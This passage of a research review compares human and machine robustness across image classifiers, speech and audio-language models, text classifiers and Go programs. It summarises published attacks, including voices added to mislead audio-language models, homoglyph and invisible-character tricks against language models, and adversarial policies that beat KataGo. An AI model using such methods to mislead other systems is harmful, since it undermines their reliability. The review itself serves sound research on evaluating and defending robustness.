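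On ImageNet, at the usual budget of 4/255, the best leaderboard entry in Bunzel's survey scores about 62 per cent. Two results outside that list are higher. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported 71.0 per cent for a model with about a billion parameters, trained on about a billion images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 71.54 per cent, so the best score rose by only about half a point in nearly two years. ImageNet scores aren't directly comparable with CIFAR-10 scores, because ImageNet has a thousand classes, which makes the task harder, and a smaller budget, which makes it easier.

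Robust classifiers also make more mistakes on clean pictures than ordinary ones do. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65 per cent accuracy on clean pictures, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5 per cent. On ImageNet the figures were 77.94 and 91.0 per cent. These mistakes lower robust accuracy too, because a picture misclassified without an attack still counts as a failure. Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier has a clean accuracy of 93.68 per cent, so 632 of its 2,629 failures, or about a quarter, were on pictures it got wrong without an attack.

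### What more computing power would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether robust accuracy was low because researchers had used too little computing power. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so they used image models to generate as many as 100 million new ones at each of several quality levels. They trained eight versions of WideResNet, a common image classifier design, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million pictures.

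They also varied the quality of the pictures by using seven generator settings. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. An FID of 0 would be a perfect match, and their generators' scores ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65.

They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test pictures. With $N$ for the number of parameters, $D$ for the number of training pictures and $F$ for the FID, it can be written as:

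$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+F)^{\eta}$$

The fitted constants are $A=6.69$, $B=9.89$, $E=0.48$, $\alpha=0.24$, $\beta=0.23$, $\zeta=-0.28$ and $\eta=0.16$. Ten times as many parameters cut the first term of the loss by 42 per cent, and ten times as many pictures cut the second by 41 per cent. The last term falls only as the generated pictures become more realistic, and it is still 0.48 when they are perfect.

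To turn a loss into an accuracy, the researchers fitted a straight line to their results:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

The paper's record classifier has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms of the loss formula are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They add up to a loss of 0.695, which corresponds to an accuracy of 73.6 per cent. The measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71 per cent, but the formula is a little less accurate than this suggests, because it predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

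The last term makes up four-fifths of that loss, so larger models and more data can remove at most the remaining fifth. The table applies the formula to larger training runs, assuming the best split of computing power between model size and data.

| Training run | Arithmetic operations | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Record classifier | about $10^{21}$ | 74% |
| Larger run, existing image generators | $10^{25}$ | 80% |
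| Larger run, perfect generated pictures | $10^{25}$ | 86% |
| Unlimited model and data, existing generators | unlimited | 84% |
| Very large run, perfect generated pictures | $10^{30}$ | 89% |
| Unlimited model and data, perfect pictures | unlimited | 90% |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance at sorting 32-by-32-pixel pictures into ten classes would take about $10^{30}$ operations, even with an unlimited supply of perfect training pictures. That is about 700 million times what their record classifier needed, and would occupy 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 for 3,000 years. By their formula, the best use of this much computing power would be to train a model with about 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion pictures.

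The figure of $10^{30}$ is very uncertain because the curve is almost flat near its ceiling, so a small change in the target enormously changes the computation required. That ceiling is 89.8 per cent, so the formula, taken literally, never reaches the human estimate of 90.46 per cent.

The estimated ceiling depends on the formula. A second formula, which allows for a model learning the flaws of poor training pictures, puts it at about 87 per cent. A simpler method, which assumes no ceiling, gives about 88 per cent for $10^{25}$ operations with existing generators, compared with 80 in the table. The straight line relating loss to accuracy can't hold everywhere, because it would give an accuracy of 126 per cent at zero loss. The slow improvement over the range the researchers tested is much better established than the exact height of the ceiling.

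The formula also describes only one family of networks and one way of training them, and better methods could do more with the same computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues showed this on a small scale. A network with 267 million parameters had set the previous record of 70.69 per cent. Using the same computing power, they trained a network with 79 million parameters on more pictures, and it scored 71.59 per cent. They conclude that substantial progress will need more efficient training methods and better architectures.

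### How people did on the attacked pictures

Their human estimate of 90.46 per cent is partly a measurement and partly an assumption. The three researchers who labelled the attacked pictures got about 1,675 of the 2,629 right on average, or 64 per cent. The estimate adds the 7,371 pictures that nobody showed them, on the assumption that people would get all of those right:

$$\frac{7{,}371+1{,}675}{10{,}000}=90.46\%$$

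They did the same calculation for GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that can describe pictures. It got 1,160 of the 2,629 right, for an overall estimate of 85.31 per cent.

The attack doesn't explain all of people's mistakes. The same three people also labelled the clean versions, and their accuracy on the attacked pictures was about 25 per cent lower. They therefore got between 85 and 89 per cent of the clean versions right, depending on whether the 25 per cent is a proportion or percentage points. That would mean they made roughly a third as many mistakes without the attack as with it. They presumably made mistakes on the clean versions because many of the pictures are small and hard to make out.

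Bartoldson and colleagues counted an adversarial image as valid if at least two of the four judges (the three people and GPT-4) named the original class, or if one person named it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. Removing the invalid ones leaves 9,273 images in the test.

| | All 10,000 pictures | 9,273 valid pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 73.71% | 79.49% |
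| Human estimate | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the invalid pictures raises the classifier's score because it got all of them wrong, so it keeps its 7,371 correct answers while the total shrinks. The human score rises because people had been right on only about 100 of the 727 removed pictures, not much more than they would get by guessing among ten classes. Some of that rise is automatic, since the rule removes pictures because people failed to label them correctly.

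Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that networks are closer to human performance than researchers had thought. This is true if researchers had assumed that people would score 100 per cent, because the gap is then about 17 points instead of 26. But removing the invalid pictures doesn't narrow the gap any further, and it makes the classifier's error rate look worse relative to people's. The classifier makes almost three times as many mistakes as people on the full set, and almost six times as many on the valid pictures.

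The classifier and most of the people chose the same wrong class for 39 per cent of the invalid pictures, or about 280. Bartoldson and colleagues call these pictures deceptive, and report that the attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs to the original photographs. They call the rest ambiguous, because no object is clearly visible. The benchmark still counts only the original label as correct, so a classifier that agreed with people on every picture would score below 100 per cent. A classifier that scored well above the human estimate would have to rely on evidence that people can't see.

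The same problem may affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a photograph of a horse that looks like something between a horse and a dog after the milder attack used in adversarial training. Training on such pictures teaches the network to call them horses. The researchers call this result preliminary and did not count how often it happens.

The human study has other limits. All three judges belonged to the research team and knew CIFAR-10 well. Nobody checked the assumption that people would classify all 7,371 pictures correctly, and each 1% they got wrong would lower the human estimate by 0.74 percentage points. The attacks targeted the classifier, not the judges.

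Bartoldson and colleagues see some support in the agreement between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling for classifiers, which are both near 90 per cent. If attacks make about a tenth of the pictures invalid, neither people nor machines can do much better than that. But the human estimate depends on which pictures fooled this particular classifier, and the ceiling depends on a long extrapolation, so the close match could be partly coincidence.

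### Larger models and more visible changes

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied how scale affects resistance to a different kind of attack. They tested 36 existing classifiers, trained on up to 22 billion images, and set no limit on the size of the changes. Some changes covered ImageNet pictures with semi-transparent geometric patterns, like those in the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Others altered the colours at random, added common kinds of image damage, or replaced photographs with artistic versions of the same objects. The researchers did not use the classifiers' gradients, so most of these tests measure resistance to unusual pictures more than to an attacker who knows the system.

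The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of pictures that a classifier gets right when clean and wrong when altered. Across the 36 classifiers, ten times as much training data was associated with a success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. Since larger models usually have more training data, the researchers also fitted both factors together. The effect of data then shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of model size was still 12.53 points.

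The quality of the data seems to matter more than these averages suggest. The most resistant classifier, the largest version of DINOv2, had a success rate of 10.3 per cent after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web did almost as well. These finished models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one factor as well as Bartoldson and colleagues' experiment could.

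The two studies seem to disagree about data, since Bartoldson and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. But they trained every network on attacks and tested it with attacks computed from its own gradients, whereas Zimmerli and colleagues mostly tested classifiers without adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues say that their trends may not hold for gradient-based attacks. The undefended classifier on RobustBench gets every attacked picture wrong, which is a reason to doubt that the trends would hold.

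Zimmerli and colleagues also tested six people on pictures from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Each person saw 25 pictures at each of four levels of difficulty, from no pattern to a pattern at about half opacity, with no time limit. Their average accuracy was above 93 per cent at every level. At the hardest level, the best of the five classifiers tested misclassified about 13 per cent of the pictures that people recognised. That difference is only a few pictures per person, so the evidence is modest, but people had a clear advantage over the weaker classifiers.

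One of the two classifiers closest to people was a ResNet-50 that the researchers had trained further on pictures with similar patterns. An ordinary ResNet-50 did badly even with the faintest pattern, so the extra training made a large difference without making the model bigger. The improvement carried over to patterns with other shapes and angles, but not to patterns in new colours. People presumably had no special practice with either kind. It is therefore much easier for a classifier to match human accuracy on a known type of change than to match people's ability to cope with unfamiliar changes.

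### What a benchmark would need to measure

A benchmark that compares classifiers with people by the label standard needs a human score on the same attacked pictures. People from outside the research team should label a sample that includes the pictures the classifier got right, so that nobody has to assume how people would label them. Bartoldson and colleagues propose having people identify the invalid pictures and then removing those from the benchmark. A single list of invalid pictures may not work for every classifier, because the attack depends on the classifier, and a photograph that becomes invalid in an attack on one network may remain recognisable in an attack on another. People therefore have to check the attacked pictures for each new classifier, unless the attack avoids changing what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues call for research on such attacks.

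Training data can also distort the comparison. Several leading CIFAR-10 classifiers were trained on tens or hundreds of millions of generated pictures. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues ask whether these pictures resemble the test pictures so closely that they inflate the scores. If so, part of the progress on the leaderboard would not carry over to other pictures. Testing the classifiers on new photographs, collected separately from the data used to build the generators, would help measure this effect.

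The mistake standard requires comparing each answer with what people see in the attacked picture, even if that differs from the original label. Robust accuracy is a poor substitute for this comparison. Reznik and colleagues made their controversial stimuli using four classifiers with robust accuracies between 42.2 and 62.3 per cent on ImageNet, yet the classifiers' agreement with people on those pictures differed by less than three points.

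## Is the gap the same in hearing and in written language?

In hearing, the gap looks much as it does in vision. Sounds computed to mislead speech recognisers rarely change what people understand, although people often notice that something is wrong with the recording. In written language, by contrast, many altered texts that mislead a model have also changed meaning for human readers, and on some everyday reasoning questions the best current models make fewer mistakes than people.

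### Noise that a machine hears as speech

An attacker can mislead a speech recogniser with noise that it transcribes as a command, or with ordinary speech or music altered so that it transcribes different words. Lepori and Firestone studied a noise attack that other researchers had published in 2016. The attack takes a spoken command, removes the sound features that a recogniser called CMU Sphinx doesn't use, and makes each speech sound as short as possible. Sphinx still recognises the command, but people lose much of what they rely on to understand it. Nobody the 2016 researchers tested could transcribe the clips, and the researchers reported that 0 per cent of listeners had heard the hidden messages.

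Lepori and Firestone argued that transcription is too demanding a test. Someone who hears only "911" in a burst of noise hasn't understood the whole command, but knows enough to worry about what the phone will do next. They ran five experiments, each with 100 people recruited online, and about three-quarters passed the attention and sound checks. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

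| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Say which of two clips contains English, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip contains speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| The same, for clips played only once, before the choices appeared | 69.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

The backwards clips have the same length, loudness and mix of frequencies as the originals, so listeners must have been picking up the patterns of speech. The sums are a stricter test because mishearing a single word usually makes the answer wrong. Listeners were right 67.8 per cent of the time even on the sums where they could not beat chance with a strategy like hearing only "minus" and choosing the smaller number.

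These results refute the figure of 0 per cent, but they don't show that people understood most of the commands. If listeners either worked out a sum or guessed, a score of 64.6 per cent means they worked out about 29 per cent of the sums. The missing-word tests also used the 20 of 54 phrases that earlier listeners had found easiest to classify. Sphinx is an older recogniser that doesn't use a neural network, so people may have more or less in common with current systems than with Sphinx.

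### Speech that only the machine mishears

When an attacker alters ordinary speech, people usually still hear the original words. In a listening test for *SirenAttack* (2019), people correctly identified 93.5 per cent of unaltered spoken commands and 92 per cent of altered ones, and nobody heard the word the attacker intended.

Listeners often notice that adversarial audio has been altered, however. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners rated 82 per cent of the original recordings as clean, but only 2 to 36 per cent of the attacked ones, depending on the method. They could still transcribe the speech correctly. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), no listener heard the hidden phrase, but 32 to 56 per cent heard something abnormal.

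More recent attacks hide the changes better by using a budget based on human hearing. A loud sound masks quieter sounds that are close to it in pitch and time. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked programs that remove background noise from speech. They calculated how loud an added sound could be in each narrow frequency band at each moment before people should be able to hear it. They then lowered these limits by at least 12 decibels, to about a sixteenth of the power or less, and ran projected gradient descent within them.

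Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers listened to the results. They could transcribe the attacked recordings reasonably well, but they could transcribe almost nothing of what the programs produced from them. When they heard pairs of attacked and clean recordings, they told them apart 59 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing, although some listeners did much better than others.

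This is strong evidence that an attack can be nearly inaudible, but weak evidence that human hearing is unusually robust, because the listeners faced a transfer attack. Schwarzer and colleagues found that an attack computed on one program also failed on programs of a different design.

*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) is a more relevant test because it describes an attack on recognisers that the attacker has never queried. Listeners reported background speech in 15.26 per cent of the attacked clips, but recognised only 3.68 per cent of the commands even after a second hearing. Their transcriptions had an average word error rate of 72 per cent with headphones and 94 per cent with loudspeakers. As in Lepori and Firestone's experiments, people picked up pieces of messages that they could not fully report.

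### Models that answer questions about sound

Audio-language models answer questions about recordings instead of just transcribing them, so an attacker can add a voice that states the wrong answer. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) tested this on videos in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*. They varied the volume of the added voice and asked 16 people whether they noticed it. The table compares the participants' ratings with the behaviour of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions.

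| Volume of the added voice | Ratings that noticed it | Ratings that understood every word | Model chose the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | – | 18.3% |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

The voice had a small effect when most people missed it, but most of its effect came at volumes that people could hear. The model's main weakness is therefore that it treats an irrelevant voice as evidence about the answer, rather than that it is too sensitive to faint sounds. A larger model isn't necessarily more resistant. Qwen3-Omni-30B chose the attacker's answer 14 per cent of the time without the voice and 61 per cent with it, compared with 10 and 32 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen and Ghadiyaram didn't test whether the voice would mislead people too, because they asked listeners only what they heard, not the questions that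 the models had to answer.

One older model, PandaGPT, was almost unaffected. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to its poor understanding of speech, so its resistance is no more impressive than that of a person who doesn't speak the language. A fair test of robustness has to check that the system can use genuine information of the same kind.

The reverse test uses sounds that mislead people. Kim, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models*, collected ten auditory illusions and tested them on 20 people with absolute pitch. Three of the illusions come mainly from acoustics or the workings of the ear, such as the missing fundamental, in which people hear a low pitch that the sound doesn't contain. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the physically correct answer on these three 73.9 per cent of the time. The other seven also depend on expectations, as when people hear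 a complete word even though noise has replaced part of it. Gemini gave the human answer on these seven 70.7 per cent of the time.

People's score on this benchmark is 100 per cent by construction, because Kim and colleagues kept only the sounds that had produced the illusion in their listeners. The models' answers are also hard to interpret. On similar sounds without an illusion, Gemini was right 73.7 per cent of the time for the first group, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and 53.5 per cent for the second, where guessing would give 45 per cent. Some of its apparent resistance and susceptibility to the illusions may therefore come from general difficulty judging the sounds. The benchmark still shows that people make systematic mistakes about sound that several models don't share.

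Part of the human advantage in hearing exists even without attacks. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), 29 people transcribed licence plate numbers from degraded recordings and generally did better than speech recognisers from Google and OpenAI. On *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary listening tasks, people score 63.3 overall and the model Kimi-Audio scores 64.0, but people lead by 64.0 to 51.9 on auditory processing. A comparison on attacked recordings should therefore also report scores on the clean versions, so that readers don't mistake ordinary mishearing for a lack of robustness.

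### What is a small change to a text?

For text, the closest equivalent of a perturbation budget is a limit on the number of words that the attacker may replace. But replacing a single word can reverse a text's meaning. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes an attack that replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". The classifier's output changed from negative to positive, and most readers would have changed their answer too.

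The search for a successful attack makes such cases more likely. Suppose that an attacker may replace three words in a 20-word sentence and has 50 candidates for each. The number of possible sentences is

$$\binom{20}{3}\times 50^3 = 142{,}500{,}000$$

and the attacker needs only one that changes the classifier's answer. If the classifier is any good, sentences whose meaning has changed will be heavily represented among those that do.

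Attackers try to preserve a text's meaning by allowing only replacement words with similar meanings, but similarity is hard to measure automatically. Some attacks use a language model to find words that fit a gap, and "dull" fits many of the same gaps as "brilliant". *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports that people generally disagreed that the replacement words kept the original meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text.

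In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) point out a more basic difference from images: a reader can see any changed letter. There are a few exceptions. For example, *perturber* (2026), a service for testing language models, can replace a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter or insert characters that don't appear on the screen. The model then receives different codes although the reader sees the same text. These tricks exploit the way computers store text rather than a difference in how people and models understand it, and a program can undo many of them by standardising the characters first.

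### How people judge altered texts

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) tested nine published word-replacement attacks on 378 people. The texts were film and service reviews of up to 50 words, and every altered review had fooled a classifier. Participants decided whether each text was positive or negative, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

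| Reviews | People gave the original label | People suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28 per cent of the altered reviews in a different class. But people disagreed with the official label for 11 per cent of the unaltered reviews, so the alterations account for only about 17 percentage points. The effect varied widely by attack method. People agreed with the original labels of reviews altered by IGA about as often as with those of unaltered reviews, but for CLARE and BAE they agreed only slightly more than half the time. The number of replaced words had no measurable relation to whether people kept the label, so limiting that number would not have kept the attacks valid.

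When participants suspected that a review had been altered, they found 45 per cent of the altered words, and when the researchers told them how many words to look for, they found 52 per cent. Ordinary readers would probably notice less, because these participants knew that a computer had altered some of the texts. CLARE and BAE changed the most labels but aroused less suspicion than average. Both use a language model to choose words that fit the sentence, which makes the result read naturally but doesn't preserve its meaning.

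Other studies give a similar range. In *TCAB*, where five people judged each of 5,581 altered texts, 67.6 per cent kept their label. *TextHacker* (2022) reported 84.5 per cent for its own attack, from a test with 20 volunteers and 20 texts. Several of the attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested did equally well, so the higher figure does not necessarily reflect bias.

A high attack success rate against a text classifier therefore overstates how far it falls short of human performance, sometimes by a lot. That doesn't mean the classifiers were robust. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people replaced words by hand while watching a classifier's response. They changed its answer in about half the cases, after 10.9 tries on average, whereas some automated attacks need thousands.

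### Setting language models against each other

Golan and colleagues avoided having to define a small change by using controversial stimuli. They compared nine language models, which assign a probability to any string of words. The simplest was a table of how often pairs of words occur together. One hundred native English speakers saw pairs of eight-word sentences and chose the sentence in each pair that they would be more likely to come across. The most human-like model was GPT-2, a 2019 forerunner of today's chatbots.

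On sentences picked at random from the website Reddit, all nine models predicted people's choices about equally well. To separate them, the researchers started with a natural sentence $s$ and replaced words to make a new sentence $s'$ that one model found improbable and another did not:

$$\min_{s'}\ \log p_1(s')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \log p_2(s')\ge \log p_2(s)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities the two models assign. For example, the search turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". GPT-2 rated the new sentence much less likely than the original, while ELECTRA, the other model, rated it at least as likely.

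When people then chose between the original and altered sentences, they usually preferred the originals. All nine models therefore failed by the mistake standard, each predicting people's choices less than half the time on the pairs where it had accepted the altered sentence. Even GPT-2 failed, sometimes on sentences found with the help of a much weaker model.

The method doesn't have to limit how much a sentence changes or assume that its meaning stays the same, because people judge the sentences afterwards. But it can't find a mistake that both models make. The results are also weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable than GPT-2.

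### Current models and misleading text

On some altered texts, current models do better than people. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday events in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer. Changing one word puts the soup on the table, so the expected answer becomes "colder", but many people and models got it wrong. People answered 71 per cent of all the questions correctly on average, compared with 87 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 90 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

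Carelessness doesn't fully explain the human errors. When a second group of 70 people got another look at the questions they had missed, they tended to repeat their mistakes, and some defended them. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the questions are somewhat ambiguous, which may have lowered everyone's scores. They wrote the questions to study reasoning and didn't search for the wording that would cause a particular person or model to make the most errors.

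The soup question contains a change that should affect people's answer, but they wrongly give the same one. Most attacks on image classifiers test for the opposite error, in which the classifier changes its answer in response to an alteration that should not matter. A system could do well on one test and badly on the other, so anyone claiming that language models are more or less robust than people has to specify which test they mean.

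Models compare less well with people when the questions include plausible wrong answers. In *Can LLMs Solve My Grandma's Riddle?* (2025), people solved 83 per cent of traditional Bangla riddles with misleading options, while the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved 56.33 per cent. Stronger models have appeared since, and some of the difference may reflect familiarity with Bangla culture rather than resistance to misleading options.

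*MisleadQA* (2026) measured how misleading context affected six models on questions they could answer correctly without it. The models gave the suggested wrong answer 29 per cent of the time when shown a true statement that didn't apply to the question, and 75 per cent of the time when shown a false statement that did. Trusting a false statement can be reasonable if the reader has no cause to doubt its source, so the 29 per cent figure is better evidence of a weakness. Measuring a gap between models and people would require giving people the same questions and statements.

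### Comparing the gap across the senses

The size of the gap can't be compared directly across images, sound and text, because a step of 8/255 in a colour value, a sound 12 decibels below the threshold of hearing and three replaced words have no common scale. The kind of gap is easier to compare. Attacks on images and recordings can use fine detail that people ignore, whereas attacks on text mostly have to use words that people also read. That probably explains why altered texts so often change people's answers too.

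The main experiment missing in hearing is a serious attempt to fool people. The altered recordings described above were all designed to mislead machines while leaving human listeners unaffected. In vision, a better choice of network made attacks on people far more effective. Researchers could try the same with sound by computing changes on a network that predicts human hearing well, then asking people which of two recordings sounds more like a given word. People's apparent resistance to audio attacks may only reflect the networks used to design those attacks so far.

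For text, the most useful comparison would give people and current models the same misleading passages, with wording optimised separately against each. Repeating Golan and colleagues' experiment with current models would also be useful, since it could reveal mistakes that ordinary questions miss.

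## Does superhuman skill bring human robustness? The evidence from Go

Superhuman skill at Go does not bring human robustness. The strongest Go programs far outplay the best professionals, yet they lose to a strategy that amateurs beat easily. Researchers who trained programs to resist this strategy kept finding new versions of it that still beat those programs. Go suits this kind of test because the attacker can only make legal moves and the rules decide who has won.

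### How to capture a ring

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties.

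In the attack, the program (White, say) surrounds a few black stones with a connected ring of its own, while Black surrounds the ring from the outside. Suppose White needs two more moves to capture the stones in the middle, and Black needs eight to capture the ring. White can play elsewhere several times, but must capture the middle stones before Black gets too close to capturing the ring. The program keeps playing elsewhere until it is too late. Black then captures the ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

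### Training an adversary

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win from a given position. Before each move, the program also searches ahead by trying out promising moves and replies. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move for a 2023 version.

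KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new network on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the new network's moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When searching ahead, the new program used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because it began by playing at random, the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved. They could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its gradients, so they had less access than in a white-box attack.

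The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo didn't search, and training the adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then blocked this tactic with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

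Training another adversary against the corrected program produced the ring attack. This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the ordinary version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo, or 10 per cent by the later estimate of Tseng and colleagues.

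The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of a real exploit, because an opponent that beat KataGo by playing better Go would beat amateurs too. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

### A person can learn the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* describes Pelrine as an amateur and the strategy as simple enough to teach. Without help from a computer, Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a handicap of nine extra stones on the board at the start. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional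 with that advantage would beat practically any opponent.

KataGo is much harder to beat in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), but he received a two-stone handicap in each game. Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that the handicap was worth about 18 points. Shin said beforehand that people cannot beat AI in an even game. By contrast, an amateur who knew about the ring weakness could give KataGo nine stones and win, although the amateur played an earlier version, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

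Other people have since used ring attacks to beat several more leading programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. The adversary transferred less well, winning 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo without further training. Pelrine had learned the general idea and could adapt it, but the adversary had learned to predict KataGo's replies, and these programs replied differently.

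### Three definitions of robustness for a game

Tseng and colleagues set out to make Go programs robust, and first had to define robustness. Their main definition underlies the mistake standard. They imagine an all-knowing observer who can hand control to a person of ordinary skill at any point in a game. If, at some point, that person would consistently and intentionally do substantially better than the program, the program is not human-robust. In Go, doing substantially better can mean winning a game that the program would have lost.

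The observer is there because a person who had to decide when to step in would need to know the program's weaknesses in advance. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as some beginners' rush to capture stones that are already doomed. This habit would foil the ring attack, but beginners would lose it as they improved.

All the programs that Tseng and colleagues tested failed by this definition. The researchers say that an amateur could defend against these attacks practically every time. Capturing the stones in the middle before it is too late is enough to stop most of the ring attacks.

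The definition covers mistakes in only one direction. If the observer let KataGo take over from a human master, KataGo would improve the result of a great many games. So a program can fail to be human-robust and still make far fewer losing mistakes than any person.

Their second definition measures how much computing an attacker needs. For a program $\pi$, it can be written as:

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{T}\big\{C(T):\ \text{the adversary from } T \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least } 1-p \text{ of games}\big\}$$

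Here $T$ is a way of training an adversary, $C(T)$ is the amount of computation it takes, and $p$ is the share of games the program may still win. The adversary must not use more computation per move than the program. Nobody can try every training method, so experiments can only give an upper limit for $R_p$, as they do for robust accuracy.

The third definition measures how quickly a program overcomes an adversary when it gets more computing per move. A robust program should be able to find its mistakes if it has time to check its work.

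### Training on known attacks

KataGo's developers began training it against the ring attack in December 2022. They started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from hand-written positions with a ring already on the board, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved program, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

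Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on later versions. They report that further training raised the adversary's win rate from 0 to 92 per cent, with 8 per cent of the computing used for the defence. The new adversary used only a slight variation of the original attack.

They also found a different weakness in KataGo's December 2023 version. In what they call the gift attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position, and the adversary arranges the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. KataGo receives the rule as part of its input, and the exchange wouldn't have helped it even if the recapture had been legal. This adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

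In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to its training. By May the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91 per cent to zero, and the ring adversary's from 65 to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new ring adversary, which won 75 per cent of games against the May version at 4,096 visits. They started from an earlier adversary, and the extra training took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). KataGo's own training had taken more than 41,000 GPU-days.

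Each time, the defence worked well against the attacks it was built for but much less well against new variations on them. Zimmerli and colleagues' classifier had a similar problem with patterned pictures. Extra training helped it with new shapes but not with new colours.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each patch stops one attack, enough patches might stop them all. Tseng and colleagues tested this by alternating between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the improved program.

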